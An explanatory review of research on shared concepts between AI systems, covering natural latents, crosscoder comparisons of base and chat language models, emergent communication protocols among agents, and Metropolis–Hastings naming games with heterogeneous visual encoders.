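Separately trained models rarely make exactly the same predictions, and the formula for approximation errors doesn't cover differences between their predictions. In the discussion of *Natural Latents*, one of the authors acknowledged that the theorems aren't always robust when agents agree only approximately on what they will observe. A different version of the theory, based on the lengths of computer programs, avoids the problem.

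Two agents can assign almost the same probabilities and still need different latents. In an extreme example, Alice thinks there is one chance in a thousand that both sensors will receive the same random message of a million bits, while Bob rules this out. They agree on everything else, so their probabilities for any event differ by at most 0.001. But under Alice's probabilities, the possible message adds about 1,000 bits of uncertainty on average, and Bob needs no latent for it. A more capable model's small advantage in prediction may likewise come from concepts that a weaker model does not need.

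Mediation is easier to relate to trained networks. If a network predicts X₂ from X₁, and one of its layers keeps everything in X₁ that helps with the prediction, that layer's output mediates between X₁ and X₂. In the lamp example, the output must contain the colour but can drop the digit. For this reason, Wentworth and Lorell expect that systems with limited capacity will represent natural latents, which would help explain why different networks often have similar representations.

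The theorem doesn't show how to extract the colour from such a layer, and the conversion could be very complicated. Real networks also don't have to retain everything useful. The same author warned in the discussion that anyone trying to apply this work directly to large language models was probably very confused about it.

The choice of parts also matters. A single coin flip gives almost no information about the coin's bias, but a batch of 500 determines it fairly well. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend grouping many observations into a few large parts, as does the related post *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*. Photographs have no such obvious division. The left and right halves of a photograph usually share its lighting, so lighting might be roughly a natural latent between them. If the parts are the photograph and its caption, lighting probably wouldn't qualify, because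 captions seldom mention it. The theorem may therefore not apply to systems that divide their experience differently.

Even when two agents agree on the parts, there may be no useful natural latent. An exact one exists only if the data fall into separate blocks, as with the red and green readings of the lamp. Each value of X₁ and each value of X₂ must belong to one block, and within a block the two parts must be independent. A single sensor that sometimes gets the colour wrong breaks this condition.

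Approximate natural latents always exist, but they can be trivial. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* describes two such latents. The first copies one part of the data, and its error is the uncertainty that remains about that part once the other part is known. The second is a constant, and its error is all the information that the parts share. In a computer search across a family of simple distributions, Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found that the best latent determined by the data was always one of these two. Other distributions they tested gave similar results.

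Suppose the lamp is red half the time and each sensor reports only a colour. If the sensors agree 90 per cent of the time, a copy has an error of 0.47 bits and a constant has an error of 0.53. With 80 per cent agreement, the errors are 0.72 and 0.28. These guarantees are weak, since the colour has only 1 bit of entropy. Larger parts that contain many readings should do better, as the batches of coin flips do, so we may learn little about images or long texts from the search. The search still provides a baseline, because an approximate natural latent is interesting only if its errors are much smaller than those of a copy or a constant.

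The related definition of a *stochastic* natural latent doesn't require the data to fully determine the latent. In an example from the discussion of *Stochastic natural latent implies deterministic natural*, a cold room fogs a mirror and gives someone goose pimples at about the same temperature. A person who has looked at the mirror learns nothing more about the temperature from their skin, but still doesn't know it exactly. Both observations do determine whether the room is cold enough to fog the mirror.

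The post claimed to prove that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, so does one that the data nearly determine. Its authors later found an invalid step that they couldn't repair. They announced a new proof a year after the original post. Stochastic natural latents are easier to find in data, so a correct proof would make the theory easier to test.

### A missing word, a coarser category or a missing concept

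Translation can fail because the receiving system lacks a symbol, a distinction or a whole concept. The table shows how these failures differ for messages translated from system A to system B.

| Failure | Example | How to recognise it | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing word | B represents horses and donkeys differently but has one symbol for both | A simple classifier can tell them apart from B's vectors | A new symbol or a longer phrase |
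| Coarser category | B represents horses and donkeys alike, as one kind of animal | B's vectors separate them from other animals but not from each other | Training B to make the distinction |
| Missing concept | A tracks whether objects are magnetic, and nothing in B does | B's vectors don't help to predict what A represents | New training, and perhaps a new sensor |

When one system's category is coarser than the other's, translation works better in one direction than the other, as in the example with three shapes. If B has one word for both horses and donkeys, and the two are equally common, the word leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about which animal it refers to. A translator into A's code then has to guess, unless A can also express "horse or donkey".

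A system can also have a concept without having one feature dedicated to it. A model that represents whether someone is married and whether they are a man has the information it needs to identify bachelors, so all it could lack is a word for them. Researchers who look for one feature that matches "bachelor" would wrongly conclude that the concept is missing.

Classifiers can mislead in the opposite way. B's vectors might preserve an animal's ear length, which would let a classifier separate horses from donkeys even if B never uses ear length. Whether B then has the distinction depends on whether having a concept requires using it.

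### Features that only one model seems to have

Researchers look for concepts that only one of two models has with *crosscoders*, networks that learn a joint dictionary of features for both. They extend the sparse autoencoders that Bangachev and colleagues used on single models. A crosscoder takes in both models' vectors for an input x and computes a strength fⱼ(x) for each feature j. Most strengths are zero. It then rebuilds each model's vector from the same strengths, but with separate directions for each model:

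h_A(x) ≈ Σ fⱼ(x) aⱼ + c_A
h_B(x) ≈ Σ fⱼ(x) bⱼ + c_B

Here aⱼ and bⱼ are feature j's directions in models A and B, and c_A and c_B are constants. If aⱼ has length zero and bⱼ doesn't, the feature seems to exist only in B. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) notes that standard crosscoders don't enforce this exclusivity during training, so researchers infer it from the lengths afterwards.

This inference can be badly wrong. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base version of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model trained to predict text, with the chat version, which was trained further for conversation. A standard crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed exclusive to the chat version, but a closer check did not confirm this for most of them.

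The cause was the penalty that standard crosscoders use to keep most features inactive. For each feature, the penalty is fⱼ(x) × (‖aⱼ‖ + ‖bⱼ‖), the strength times the sum of the two lengths, and this leads to two errors.

*Shrinkage* removes a direction that makes only a small contribution. Suppose a feature with a strength of 1 should have length 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model. If the crosscoder minimises the squared error plus a penalty of 0.2 per unit of length, the best lengths are 0.9 and 0. The crosscoder leaves out the base model's direction, even though the base model has the feature, because including it would add more penalty than it would remove in error.

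*Decoupling* splits a shared concept between separate features. A shared feature with length 1 in each model adds 2 to the penalty when its strength is 1. Two features that represent the same concept at the same strength, each with length 1 in only one model, also add 2 in total, so the penalty is the same either way. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions, although the crosscoder had classified one feature as exclusive to the base model and the other as exclusive to the chat model. In other cases, the base model's share of the concept can be spread over a combination of features.

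To detect both errors, they took the direction of each supposedly exclusive feature and calculated how much of it best fitted each model's vectors. The ratio of the base model's value to the chat model's is near 0 for a feature specific to the chat model and near 1 for one equally present in both. They calculated this ratio separately for what the crosscoder had reconstructed and what it had missed, to tell whether decoupling or shrinkage was responsible.

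A different training rule, BatchTopK, largely fixed the problem. It limits the number of features that can be active across a batch of texts, and puts no direct penalty on length. Duplicating a shared concept uses two of the allowed active features instead of one, and shrinking a useful direction to zero does not improve the crosscoder's training score. Most of the features that this version classified as exclusive to the chat model passed the check. Some were active when a user stated something false, and others when a user asked about the model's own feelings. About 40 per cent were active mainly on the special markers that separate the turns of a conversation.

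Minder and colleagues tested whether these features affect what the chat model writes. They added features to the base model's internal state, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how much this closed the gap to the chat model's usual predictions. Of the 3,176 features that BatchTopK ranked as most exclusive, the top half closed 50 per cent of the gap near the start of a response and the bottom half only 6 per cent, so the ranking reflects differences in behaviour. But the complete dictionary closed only 59 per cent of the gap over full responses, so it does not capture much of what distinguishes the two models.

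The two versions of Gemma also share most of their training, so the experiment doesn't show how many exclusive concepts separately trained systems would have. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) applies the method to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few specialised subnetworks, and dense models, which use the whole network for every token. Its crosscoder reserves some features for what the models have in common and penalises those features less, so the exclusive features can represent the differences.

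A feature that passes the check for shrinkage and decoupling may still not be a new concept. Minder and colleagues say they can't distinguish a concept learned during chat training from an existing one that has become active in different circumstances. For example, the base model might already represent false statements, and the chat model might only have learned to single out those that come from a user. The researchers also examined only one middle layer of each model, so a concept that seems missing there could still be present in another layer.

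## What happens when agents with different protocols meet?

Two agents can have all the concepts they need for a task and still fail at it together because neither has learned the other's code. Researchers can add a translator or let the agents keep learning after they meet. Several experiments have studied how this further learning affects their codes.

### Pairing agents with strangers

Agents that succeed with their training partners may rely on choices that only those partners know. Researchers test for this with *cross-play*, in which they pair agents from separate training runs. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score of two separately trained pairs, A and B, as

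XP(A, B) = ½ [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)]

where J is the average reward and the subscripts give each player's role. In a signalling game, A₁ would be A's sender and B₂ would be B's receiver. *Self-play* is the score of partners who trained together. A large gap between the two averages means that the agents depend on private conventions.

In the cup-and-key game, every pair scores 100 per cent in self-play. If half of the training runs end in each protocol, about half of the pairings between runs win every round and the rest lose every round, so the cross-play average is 50 per cent, the same as guessing. With ten objects and ten symbols, two codes chosen at random agree on one object on average, so agents from different runs would again do no better than guessing. A cross-play average can combine pairings that always win with pairings that always lose, and Wolski and colleagues found that cross-play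 scores do tend to form separate clusters.

Trained networks can do just as badly with unfamiliar partners. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) reports that communication raised the success rate of partners trained together by 0.288. Across 90 combinations of senders and receivers from ten different runs, the average gain was 0.001, and communication lowered the success rate in 51 of them. In the two games of *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (2023), agents did particularly badly with partners trained by a different method.

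Pairing agents trained from different random seeds is an easy test to run, and *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) argues that agents who fail it are unlikely to cooperate with anyone outside their own method. Passing is weaker evidence that they can cooperate with outsiders, because two companies' programs would differ in more than the seed. Wolski and colleagues therefore trained 22 versions of one program on a cooperative game called Yokai, varying details such as the network design and the learning rate schedule, and kept the 11 that played well with their own partners. Pairs from the same version but different seeds scored 4.89, and pairs from different versions scored 4.85, so the details hardly mattered. But this was one game, and all the versions used the same training method, Other-Play, which is designed for cooperation with strangers.

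### Codes that a stranger could guess

Other-Play discourages agents from relying on arbitrary choices between interchangeable options. In the cup-and-key game, this would prevent mismatched codes but also leave the agents with no code, because any use of X and Y is arbitrary. To share a code, agents that have not trained together need some difference between the symbols that each can discover independently.

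In *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021), messages take energy to send, and some meanings are more common than others. Suppose the cup is the target in 80 per cent of rounds, and sending X takes 1 unit of energy while Y takes 2. Using X for the cup and Y otherwise takes an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 units per round, while the opposite code takes 1.8. Two agents that have never met therefore both have a reason to choose the code that takes less energy.

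A message can also resemble what it refers to. In *Drawing with Strangers* (Kim, 2026), the sender draws a picture with straight strokes, and the receiver picks the target from ten images. The sender and receiver see different images of the same kind of thing, such as two handwritten sevens. Kim trained 16 separate groups of each size, including groups of one, in which the agent practised only with itself. Kim then paired agents from different groups.

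| Images | Success with strangers, groups of one | Success with strangers, largest groups | Success within a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 22.9% | 89.8% (256 agents) | 95% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 15.7% | 46.0% (64 agents) | 60% |

Random guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. Agents in larger groups drew less like one another but more like agents in other groups. Their sketches were also closer to reference drawings that a program had made purely to resemble the images, and agents whose sketches were closer to these did better with strangers. In a group of 256, drawing something that resembles the target is more useful than a habit that only one partner understands, because it can help with any partner. The sketches still looked highly abstract to people. All the groups used the same network design and image collection, so the strangers in Kim's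 study had much more in common than two systems from different makers would.

### One pair can have two codes

An agent that both sends and receives signals can use a different code in each role. *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) describes two agents in separate rooms. The sender sees a red or green light, and the receiver hears a signal and opens or closes a switch. Neither sees what the other sees or does, but both receive the same reward. The agents take turns sending and receiving, and they win every round with the following arrangement.

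| | Signal for red | Signal for green | Takes X to mean | Takes Y to mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | X | Y | green | red |
| Agent 2 | Y | X | red | green |

Agent 1 would misunderstand its own signals, but it never receives them. At the end of training, the pairs succeeded in every round, yet in 51 per cent of rounds the sender would have responded to its own signal differently from its partner. When a third agent joined, one partner could send it X to mean red while the other sent X to mean green, and the agents had no way to keep separate codes for separate partners. After 10,000 more rounds, the average reward was 0.80, where 1 is perfect and guessing earns 0.

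Three agents that all played one another from the start nearly always ended up with one code, and a fourth could join without lasting harm. This is because each listener forces its partners to send the same signals. Agent 3 listens to agents 1 and 2, so those two must match, and agent 1 likewise forces agents 2 and 3 to match. If agents 2 and 3 never play each other, agent 1 can keep sending in a different code from theirs. When Kondylidis and colleagues blocked one pairing in this way, the agents again did well until they had to play everyone.

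Graesser, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, found the same threshold with neural networks. Two agents could play well together, but an agent paired with itself did no better than guessing. In groups of three or more, agents did as well with themselves as with others.

### When communities come into contact

Graesser and colleagues then studied what happens when whole communities meet. In their game, two agents each see a random half of an image containing one coloured shape. Both also see ten captions, such as "there is a blue square". They exchange eight-bit messages, then each chooses a caption, and they succeed if both choose correctly.

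The experiment had three stages:

1. Two communities trained separately until each had its own protocol.
2. The researchers connected some agents across the communities. These bridge agents played with partners from both sides, while the others played only within their own community.
3. All the agents continued training, and the researchers tested pairs from different communities, including pairs that had never played together.

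With ten agents in each community, the bridge agents learned to communicate with the other community first, but the rest soon caught up. The amount of contact between the communities mattered up to a point. The table gives success rates between the communities after 200,000 games, when games between communities were twice as frequent as games within them.

| Chance that two agents from different communities were connected | Success between communities |
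|---|---|
| 10% | 42.1% |
| 15% | 51.1% |
| 20% | 65.6% |
| 50% | 66.7% |
| 75% | 66.3% |

To find out which community's protocol had survived, Graesser and colleagues saved copies of the agents from before contact and had them play with the later ones. The first community always had ten agents, and the second had three to ten. When the sizes were clearly unequal, the old majority agents could communicate almost perfectly with the new population, while the old minority agents did only about as well as chance. When the sizes were equal or nearly equal, old agents from both communities did better than chance, but neither old protocol closely matched the new one. Graesser and colleagues compare this mixed protocol to a creole, a language that forms when speakers of different languages mix.

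The majority's success may have been due to exposure. In these tests, half of all games were between the communities. With ten agents in the majority and three in the minority, an average minority member played about 89 per cent of its games with the majority, while an average majority member played only about 35 per cent of its games with the minority. Minority agents therefore had much more to gain from changing their protocol, regardless of which protocol was better.

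The mixed protocols were also simpler, in the sense that senders' choices of message had lower entropy. Entropy fell after contact in all four cases that Graesser and colleagues examined, and it fell most when the communities were similar in size. However, entropy is higher when an agent has many ways of expressing the same thing, so a fall could mean that the agents had dropped synonyms rather than distinctions.

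In a chain of five communities, agents in neighbouring communities understood each other almost as well as agents in the same community did, but agents at the two ends couldn't communicate at all. When every community had contact with every other, this decline with distance disappeared.

Later simulations partly support these results. In *NeLLCom-X* (2024), pairs of agents that had learned different starting languages quickly adapted towards one that both could understand. *Spatial community structure impedes language amalgamation in a population-based iterated learning model* (2023) found that communities with no spatial arrangement needed only a little contact to develop a common language. When communities were arranged in a ring, neighbours formed shared languages that then competed and resisted merging. In real populations, agents may share a style because similar agents join the same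 groups, rather than because they learn from each other. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) examined 42 communities of AI agents on an online platform and found that in 41 of them, newcomers already wrote like the group they joined.

Graesser and colleagues write that their agents prefer to integrate or assimilate, but the experiment tested only whether agents adopted a message code, which is a weaker outcome. All the agents processed images with the same frozen network, so the minority had no visual representations of its own to lose.

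### Learning a foreign language through pictures

Agents can also learn to understand another code without giving up their own. In *Emergent Translation in Multi-Agent Communication* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2017), the agents spoke human languages, such as English and Japanese. One agent described a photograph in its own language, and the other had to pick it over a distractor. The agents then swapped roles. The English and Japanese captions used in training belonged to different photographs, so no sentence came with a translation.

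To win, the Japanese speaker had to place its vector for an English sentence near its vector for the right photograph. It could therefore translate an English sentence by encoding it and then describing the resulting vector in Japanese, as though the vector came from a photograph.

The table compares BLEU scores for the best version of this system, the best alternative that used the same kind of unpaired captions but no communication, and a system trained on matching sentences in both languages.

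| Translation | No communication | Image game | Paired sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, professional translations | 5.13 | 6.49 | 17.21 |
| English to German, separate captions | 13.53 | 14.93 | 19.99 |
| English to Japanese, separate captions | 33.10 | 35.25 | 38.55 |

Communication added about 1 to 2 points, which suggests that most of the system's ability came from the photographs. The system failed to translate without a shared visual modality, and it did poorly on abstract sentences. Both agents also used the same image network.

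The best English–Japanese scores came from agents that kept their own language and image processing frozen and trained only the part that interpreted the foreign language. Each agent continued to speak its own language, so the two could understand each other without sharing a language or adopting the other's. This requires much more training in a large community, because every agent needs to learn to understand every other language. Lee and colleagues tried it with agents that spoke English, German and French. The three-way community translated better than separate pairs when it had more data, but about equally well with the same amount.

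### Agents that see differently

The agents in these experiments had nearly identical vision. *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks* (Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues, 2023) tested whether networks with different designs and training could develop a protocol together. Of its seven pretrained image networks, five had learned to classify ImageNet images, one had learned from ImageNet without labels, and one had learned from MS-COCO.

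All seven networks stayed frozen. Each agent had only a small trainable part for communication, and a round of the game went like this:

1. The sender's image network turns the target photograph into a vector.
2. A single linear layer converts this vector into a message of 16 or 64 numbers.
3. The receiver's image network processes 64 candidate photographs, and two small layers convert the results into vectors of the same length as the message.
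4. The receiver picks the candidate whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the message.
5. Training uses the receiver's error to adjust the communication layers of both agents.

Matched pairs used the same image network on both sides, and mismatched pairs used two different ones. In the population, all seven senders played with all seven receivers. The table gives the percentage of correct choices. Guessing would give 1.6 per cent, or 3.1 per cent in the tests with one category.

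| Test | Numbers per message | Matched pairs | Mismatched pairs | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs from familiar categories | 16 | 99.3 | 95.3 | 96.8 |
| New photographs from familiar categories | 64 | 98.6 | 99.2 | 98.2 |
| Unfamiliar categories | 16 | 90.5 | 62.9 | 72.2 |
| Unfamiliar categories | 64 | 94.8 | 82.2 | 72.2 |
| All candidates from one category | 16 | 47.2 | 31.0 | 34.7 |
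| All candidates from one category | 64 | 47.4 | 48.6 | 36.5 |
| Celebrity faces | 64 | 98.1 | 48.1 | 38.3 |

Agents with different image networks thus had little difficulty communicating about familiar kinds of photograph. Mahaut and colleagues also found no significant correlation between two networks' similarity, measured by RSA, and how well or quickly the agents learned to communicate. But most scores were near the maximum, so there was little variation that similarity could explain.

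The unfamiliar categories included trees and professions, such as olive trees and carpenters. Mismatched pairs lost much more accuracy on these than matched pairs did, and the gap was even larger for faces. Training had apparently aligned the mismatched networks on the distinctions it covered but left them poorly aligned on others. Matched pairs are two copies of the same network, so they have the same features for faces whether or not their training included faces. On Places205, a collection of scenes, mismatched pairs still scored 94.7 per cent, perhaps because many scenes contain familiar objects.

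The messages did carry more than shallow image properties. Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents had communicated successfully about random noise, but these agents did no better than chance when tested on it. Mahaut and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to break one sender's messages into features. One feature responded to black dogs of several breeds on white backgrounds, including a drawing. Among scenes without dogs, the closest matches were pictures of dark objects against snow or a tablecloth. The feature may therefore represent a combination of colours and shapes that usually indicates a dog in the training photographs, rather than dogs as such.

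### A newcomer joins

Mahaut and colleagues next added an agent with a different image network to a trained pair or to a community of six senders and six receivers. They froze the communication layers of the existing agents, so only the newcomer could adapt. With 64-number messages, every newcomer reached at least 90 per cent accuracy. Senders and receivers each averaged 97 per cent when they joined a community and 95 per cent when they joined a pair. With 16-number messages, senders that joined a pair averaged only 88 per cent.

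Newcomers learned the existing protocol faster than an enlarged community could develop one from scratch. The comparison somewhat favours the newcomers, because each agent in the full population saw only a seventh of the photographs in each pass through the data. But the protocol was clearly easy to learn, since four other kinds of image network that had played no part in developing it scored above 95 per cent after a single pass.

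The networks would not have reached this protocol independently. Messages from two senders trained in separate pairs differed about as much for the same photograph as for different photographs. This fits Levy and colleagues' finding that translation scores for the same photographs didn't correlate between protocols. Senders trained in one population, by contrast, used very similar messages. A newcomer needed contact with the community to learn the protocol, even though its vision had been trained on much the same data.

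### What the newcomer gives up

The newcomer adopts the community's code, but its image network stays exactly as it was, so this isn't assimilation.

The code still limits what the newcomer can communicate. Suppose the existing receivers use one number in the message for size and another for furriness, and the newcomer's image network also registers stripes. The newcomer can distinguish a zebra from a horse of the same size and furriness, but if it follows the code, it sends the same message for both. If it changes one of the numbers to indicate stripes, the receivers interpret the change as a difference in size or furriness, and because they are frozen, they can't learn the new meaning. Letting both sides adapt could add stripes to the code, but only if the receivers' image networks also register them.

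The tests with candidates from one category are consistent with such a limit, since agents that had practised telling magpies from swans were much worse at telling one magpie from another. The code may not be the only cause, because most of the image networks had learned to sort photographs into categories, and their outputs may already have lost some of the differences between magpies.

These results also depend on the agents having a lot in common. Nearly all the image networks had been trained on ImageNet, and the communication games used other photographs from it. The agents trained together on a shared objective, which some other ways of forming shared symbols don't require. Even the newcomer had direct help, because the error in the receiver's choice passed back through the message to a sender that was learning. Two robots from rival companies could exchange messages but lack this kind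 of access to each other's vectors.

A community can use more than one code. In informal tests with discrete symbols, Mahaut and colleagues found that receivers seemed to learn several senders' protocols at once. Each sender could then keep its own code, as Lee and colleagues' speakers kept their own languages, while the receivers did the extra learning.

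## Can agents that perceive differently share symbols and keep their own representations?

Tadahiro Taniguchi of Kyoto University and his collaborators study games in which the agents share no training objective, unlike the agents of Mahaut and colleagues. The agents exchange nothing except symbols, and each learns only from its own observations.

### A symbol as a shared hidden variable

Predictive coding is the theory that the brain forms internal representations because they help it predict what it will sense. *Collective predictive coding hypothesis* (Taniguchi, 2024) extends the theory to groups. Under this hypothesis, a language is like a representation that a community forms to account for what all its members observe, even though no member can directly access another's internal representations. *Generative Emergent Communication* (Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues, 2025) applies the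 same idea to large language models, which it describes as collective world models.

The unusual goal of communication here is to build a good joint representation of the world without central control. *Recursive Metropolis-Hastings naming game*, which extends the theory's main game to more than two agents, notes that referential games aim to have the listener pick the right object, and that another tradition aims to have everyone use the same sign.

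In the mathematical version, two agents look at the same object. Each has its own observation o and its own representation z, and the symbol w is a hidden variable behind both:

p(w, z, o) = p(w) × p(z_A | w) p(o_A | z_A) × p(z_B | w) p(o_B | z_B)

The agents share only the symbol w. The term p(z_A | w) describes what w means to agent A, and p(z_B | w) describes what it means to agent B. "Dog" might correspond to one region of A's space and a quite different region of B's, and the two spaces may not even have the same number of dimensions.

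*From joint attention to shared symbols* (Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa, 2026) uses joint attention, in which two individuals attend to the same thing, to derive a hidden variable that their private representations have in common. Suppose half of all objects are animals and half are vehicles, and each agent's internal state is "furry" for 90 per cent of animals and 10 per cent of vehicles, and "smooth" otherwise. Each agent is then in the "furry" state half the time. If they looked at unrelated objects, both would be in that state in 25 per cent of cases. When they look at the same object, both are in it in 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1², or 41 per cent, of cases. The logarithm of the ratio, ln(0.41/0.25) ≈ 0.49, measures how strongly the common object associates these two states. When one agent's state is "furry" and the other's is "smooth", the value is ln(0.09/0.25) ≈ −1.02. The category,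 animal or vehicle, explains all of this dependence, so it is a natural candidate for a shared symbol.

The category of a real object rarely explains everything that two agents both perceive about it. Two agents looking at an unusually large dog may both register its size, which the word "dog" doesn't account for. Collective predictive coding ignores this extra shared information. In Wentworth and Lorell's terms, it assumes that the symbol mediates between the agents' representations. The derivation also assumes that the world comes in categories and that the agents are already attending to the same object.

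### A listener that can say no

If the two agents' brains were connected, someone could compute the symbol from both representations at once. Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication through Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game with Deep Generative Models*, show how a game can replace this connection:

1. Both agents look at the same object from their own viewpoints, and each forms its own representation.
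2. The speaker draws a name at random, with higher odds for names that fit its representation.
3. The listener, which already has a name for the object, compares how well each name predicts its own representation.
4. If the proposed name fits at least as well, the listener adopts it. If it fits worse, the listener adopts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the two fits, and otherwise keeps its own.
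5. After going through all the objects, the listener updates what its names mean, and the agents swap roles.

The acceptance probability is

r = min(1, p(z_L | w*) / p(z_L | w))

where z_L is the listener's representation, w* the proposed name and w the listener's current one. The formula comes from the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a probability distribution that is hard to compute directly. Here the target is the distribution of names given both agents' representations, which is proportional to p(w | z_S) × p(z_L | w), with z_S for the speaker's representation. The algorithm compares the target's value for the two names and corrects for how often the speaker proposes each. Since the speaker draws its proposals from p(w | z_S), this term cancels. The listener can therefore compute the ratio without knowing anything about the speaker's internal state.

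Suppose the agents see a distant animal and have two names, X and Y. The speaker's view gives X a probability of 0.8 and Y 0.2. The listener's representation has a probability of 0.1 under X and 0.3 under Y.

If the listener holds Y and the speaker proposes X, the listener accepts with probability 0.1/0.3, or one third. If it holds X and the speaker proposes Y, it always accepts. In each round, it switches from Y to X with probability 0.8 × ⅓ ≈ 0.27 and from X to Y with probability 0.2. Over many rounds, it holds X about 57 per cent of the time. Combining both views directly with Bayes' rule gives the same answer, since 0.08/(0.08 + 0.06) ≈ 0.57. A listener that copied every proposal would hold X 80 per cent of the time, while one that started with no preference between the names and relied only on its own view would hold X 25 per cent of the time.

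Taniguchi and colleagues prove that the whole game, including the updates, is a Metropolis–Hastings sampler for the joint model. The proof assumes that the agents draw every quantity from its exact distribution, which neural networks can only approximate. Nobody rewards the agents or tells them whether they were right. The researchers chose this design partly because children learn most words without explicit feedback, as the psychologist Michael Tomasello has pointed out.

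People seem to behave a little like these listeners. In *Metropolis-Hastings algorithm in joint-attention naming game*, Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues (2023) had pairs of participants categorise and name objects, and recorded when each accepted the other's names. The participants' choices followed the formula to some extent, and the formula predicted those choices better than four alternative rules did.

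### Captions from different eyes

In the 2022 experiments, both agents had the same kind of visual network and saw rotated copies of the same pictures. In *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi (2026) gave their agents different frozen image encoders. The agents played a version of the game called the Metropolis–Hastings Captioning Game, which replaces the name with a caption of five tokens from a vocabulary of 100. The parts of each agent that write and read captions start with random weights, so the tokens have no meaning at first.

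The two agents train on about 118,000 photographs from MS-COCO, and each sees a differently cropped and sometimes mirrored version of every photograph. The speaker and the listener each write a caption. The listener then estimates how probable its visual representation is under each caption and applies the acceptance rule. For example, if its representation is 0.6 times as probable under the speaker's caption as under its own, it adopts the speaker's caption 60 per cent of the time. The listener then trains on whichever caption it adopted or kept for that photograph. The agents share no reward or weights and exchange no correction signals.

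The rule is only approximate in this setting. It assumes that the captions a speaker tends to write are also the ones that best fit its own model of what captions mean, which isn't true of an untrained agent. The rank correlation between a caption's likelihood and its fit was −0.03 at the start and rose to about 0.77 after 40 rounds of training.

Ochiai and colleagues compared three pairings. Agent A always used the base version of the image encoder DINOv2. Agent B used either the same encoder, a smaller version of DINOv2, or MAE, which learned by filling in hidden parts of images. All of these encoders were trained without human labels, so a doubt about many earlier experiments does not apply here. The table gives averages and standard deviations over three random seeds, measured on 5,000 new photographs. Its first row compares the two agents' encoders by RSA.

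| | Same encoder | Moderate mismatch (small DINOv2) | Strong mismatch (MAE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the encoders (RSA) | 1.000 | 0.417 | 0.074 |
| Image-to-text retrieval | 92.3% ± 1.4 | 87.6% ± 2.6 | 59.0% ± 7.1 |
| Text-to-image retrieval | 75.5% ± 4.6 | 62.0% ± 7.1 | 35.5% ± 12.0 |
| Shared captions | 77.7 ± 18.5 | 47.3 ± 9.3 | 11.0 ± 7.2 |
| Object categories per shared caption | 9.5 ± 1.0 | 8.7 ± 1.6 | 20.7 ± 9.9 |

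In image-to-text retrieval, an agent gets a photograph and must pick its caption out of ten that the other agent wrote. In text-to-image retrieval, it gets a caption and must pick the matching photograph out of ten. Random guessing would be 10 per cent accurate in both tasks.

The image-to-text scores probably overstate the agents' performance. Photographs with identical captions produce a tie, so the score depends on how the test breaks ties. In a control condition with only about 3.5 different captions, agents still scored 52.8 per cent. If the test broke ties at random, even four equally common captions would allow only about 38 per cent, so it seems to have counted many ties as correct. The text-to-image test doesn't have this problem, because its candidates are different photographs. Its scores fall more steeply as mismatch increases, but even the most mismatched agents scored well above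 chance.

A caption counts as shared if both agents gave it to the same photographs at least ten times. Moderate mismatch reduced the number of shared captions by 39 per cent. Those that remained were about as specific as the matched pair's captions, and some covered nearly the same photographs. Ochiai and colleagues suggest that the game may have kept only the concepts that both encoders support, though it could also have sharpened individual captions, and three seeds are too few to tell. Under strong mismatch, the agents shared only 11 captions on average, and these were much broader.

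### Whose vision do the captions follow?

A shared caption could reflect what both agents see or mainly what one of them sees. Ochiai and colleagues measured this by comparing three sets of distances between photographs: those in A's vision, those in B's, and those between the captions, which count the positions where two captions differ. For agent A, the bias is

Δ_A = ρ(captions_A, vision_A | vision_B) − ρ(captions_A, vision_B | vision_A)

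where ρ is a rank correlation and the bar means "after removing what this other set explains". Under strong mismatch, A's captions had a correlation of 0.130 with A's own vision and 0.053 with B's, so Δ_A was 0.077. A positive value means that an agent's captions follow its own vision more closely, and a negative one that they follow its partner's.

| Pairing | Agent | Bias after the game | Bias without communication |
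|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate mismatch | A | 0.031 ± 0.029 | 0.022 ± 0.016 |
| Moderate mismatch | B | −0.024 ± 0.031 | 0.004 ± 0.013 |
| Strong mismatch | A | 0.077 ± 0.050 | 0.043 ± 0.010 |
| Strong mismatch | B | −0.037 ± 0.021 | 0.287 ± 0.124 |

Both agents' captions leaned towards A's vision on average. Under moderate mismatch, the lean is about the size of the variation between seeds and could easily be noise. Under strong mismatch it is larger, but A's captions already leaned towards A's vision by 0.043 when the agents didn't communicate.

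The best evidence comes from B. On its own, B wrote captions that closely followed its own vision. After the game, its captions followed A's vision slightly more than B's in all three seeds. The plain correlation between B's captions and B's vision fell from 0.298 to 0.078. B had learned a code that A could read, but its captions reflected much less of how B saw the photographs.

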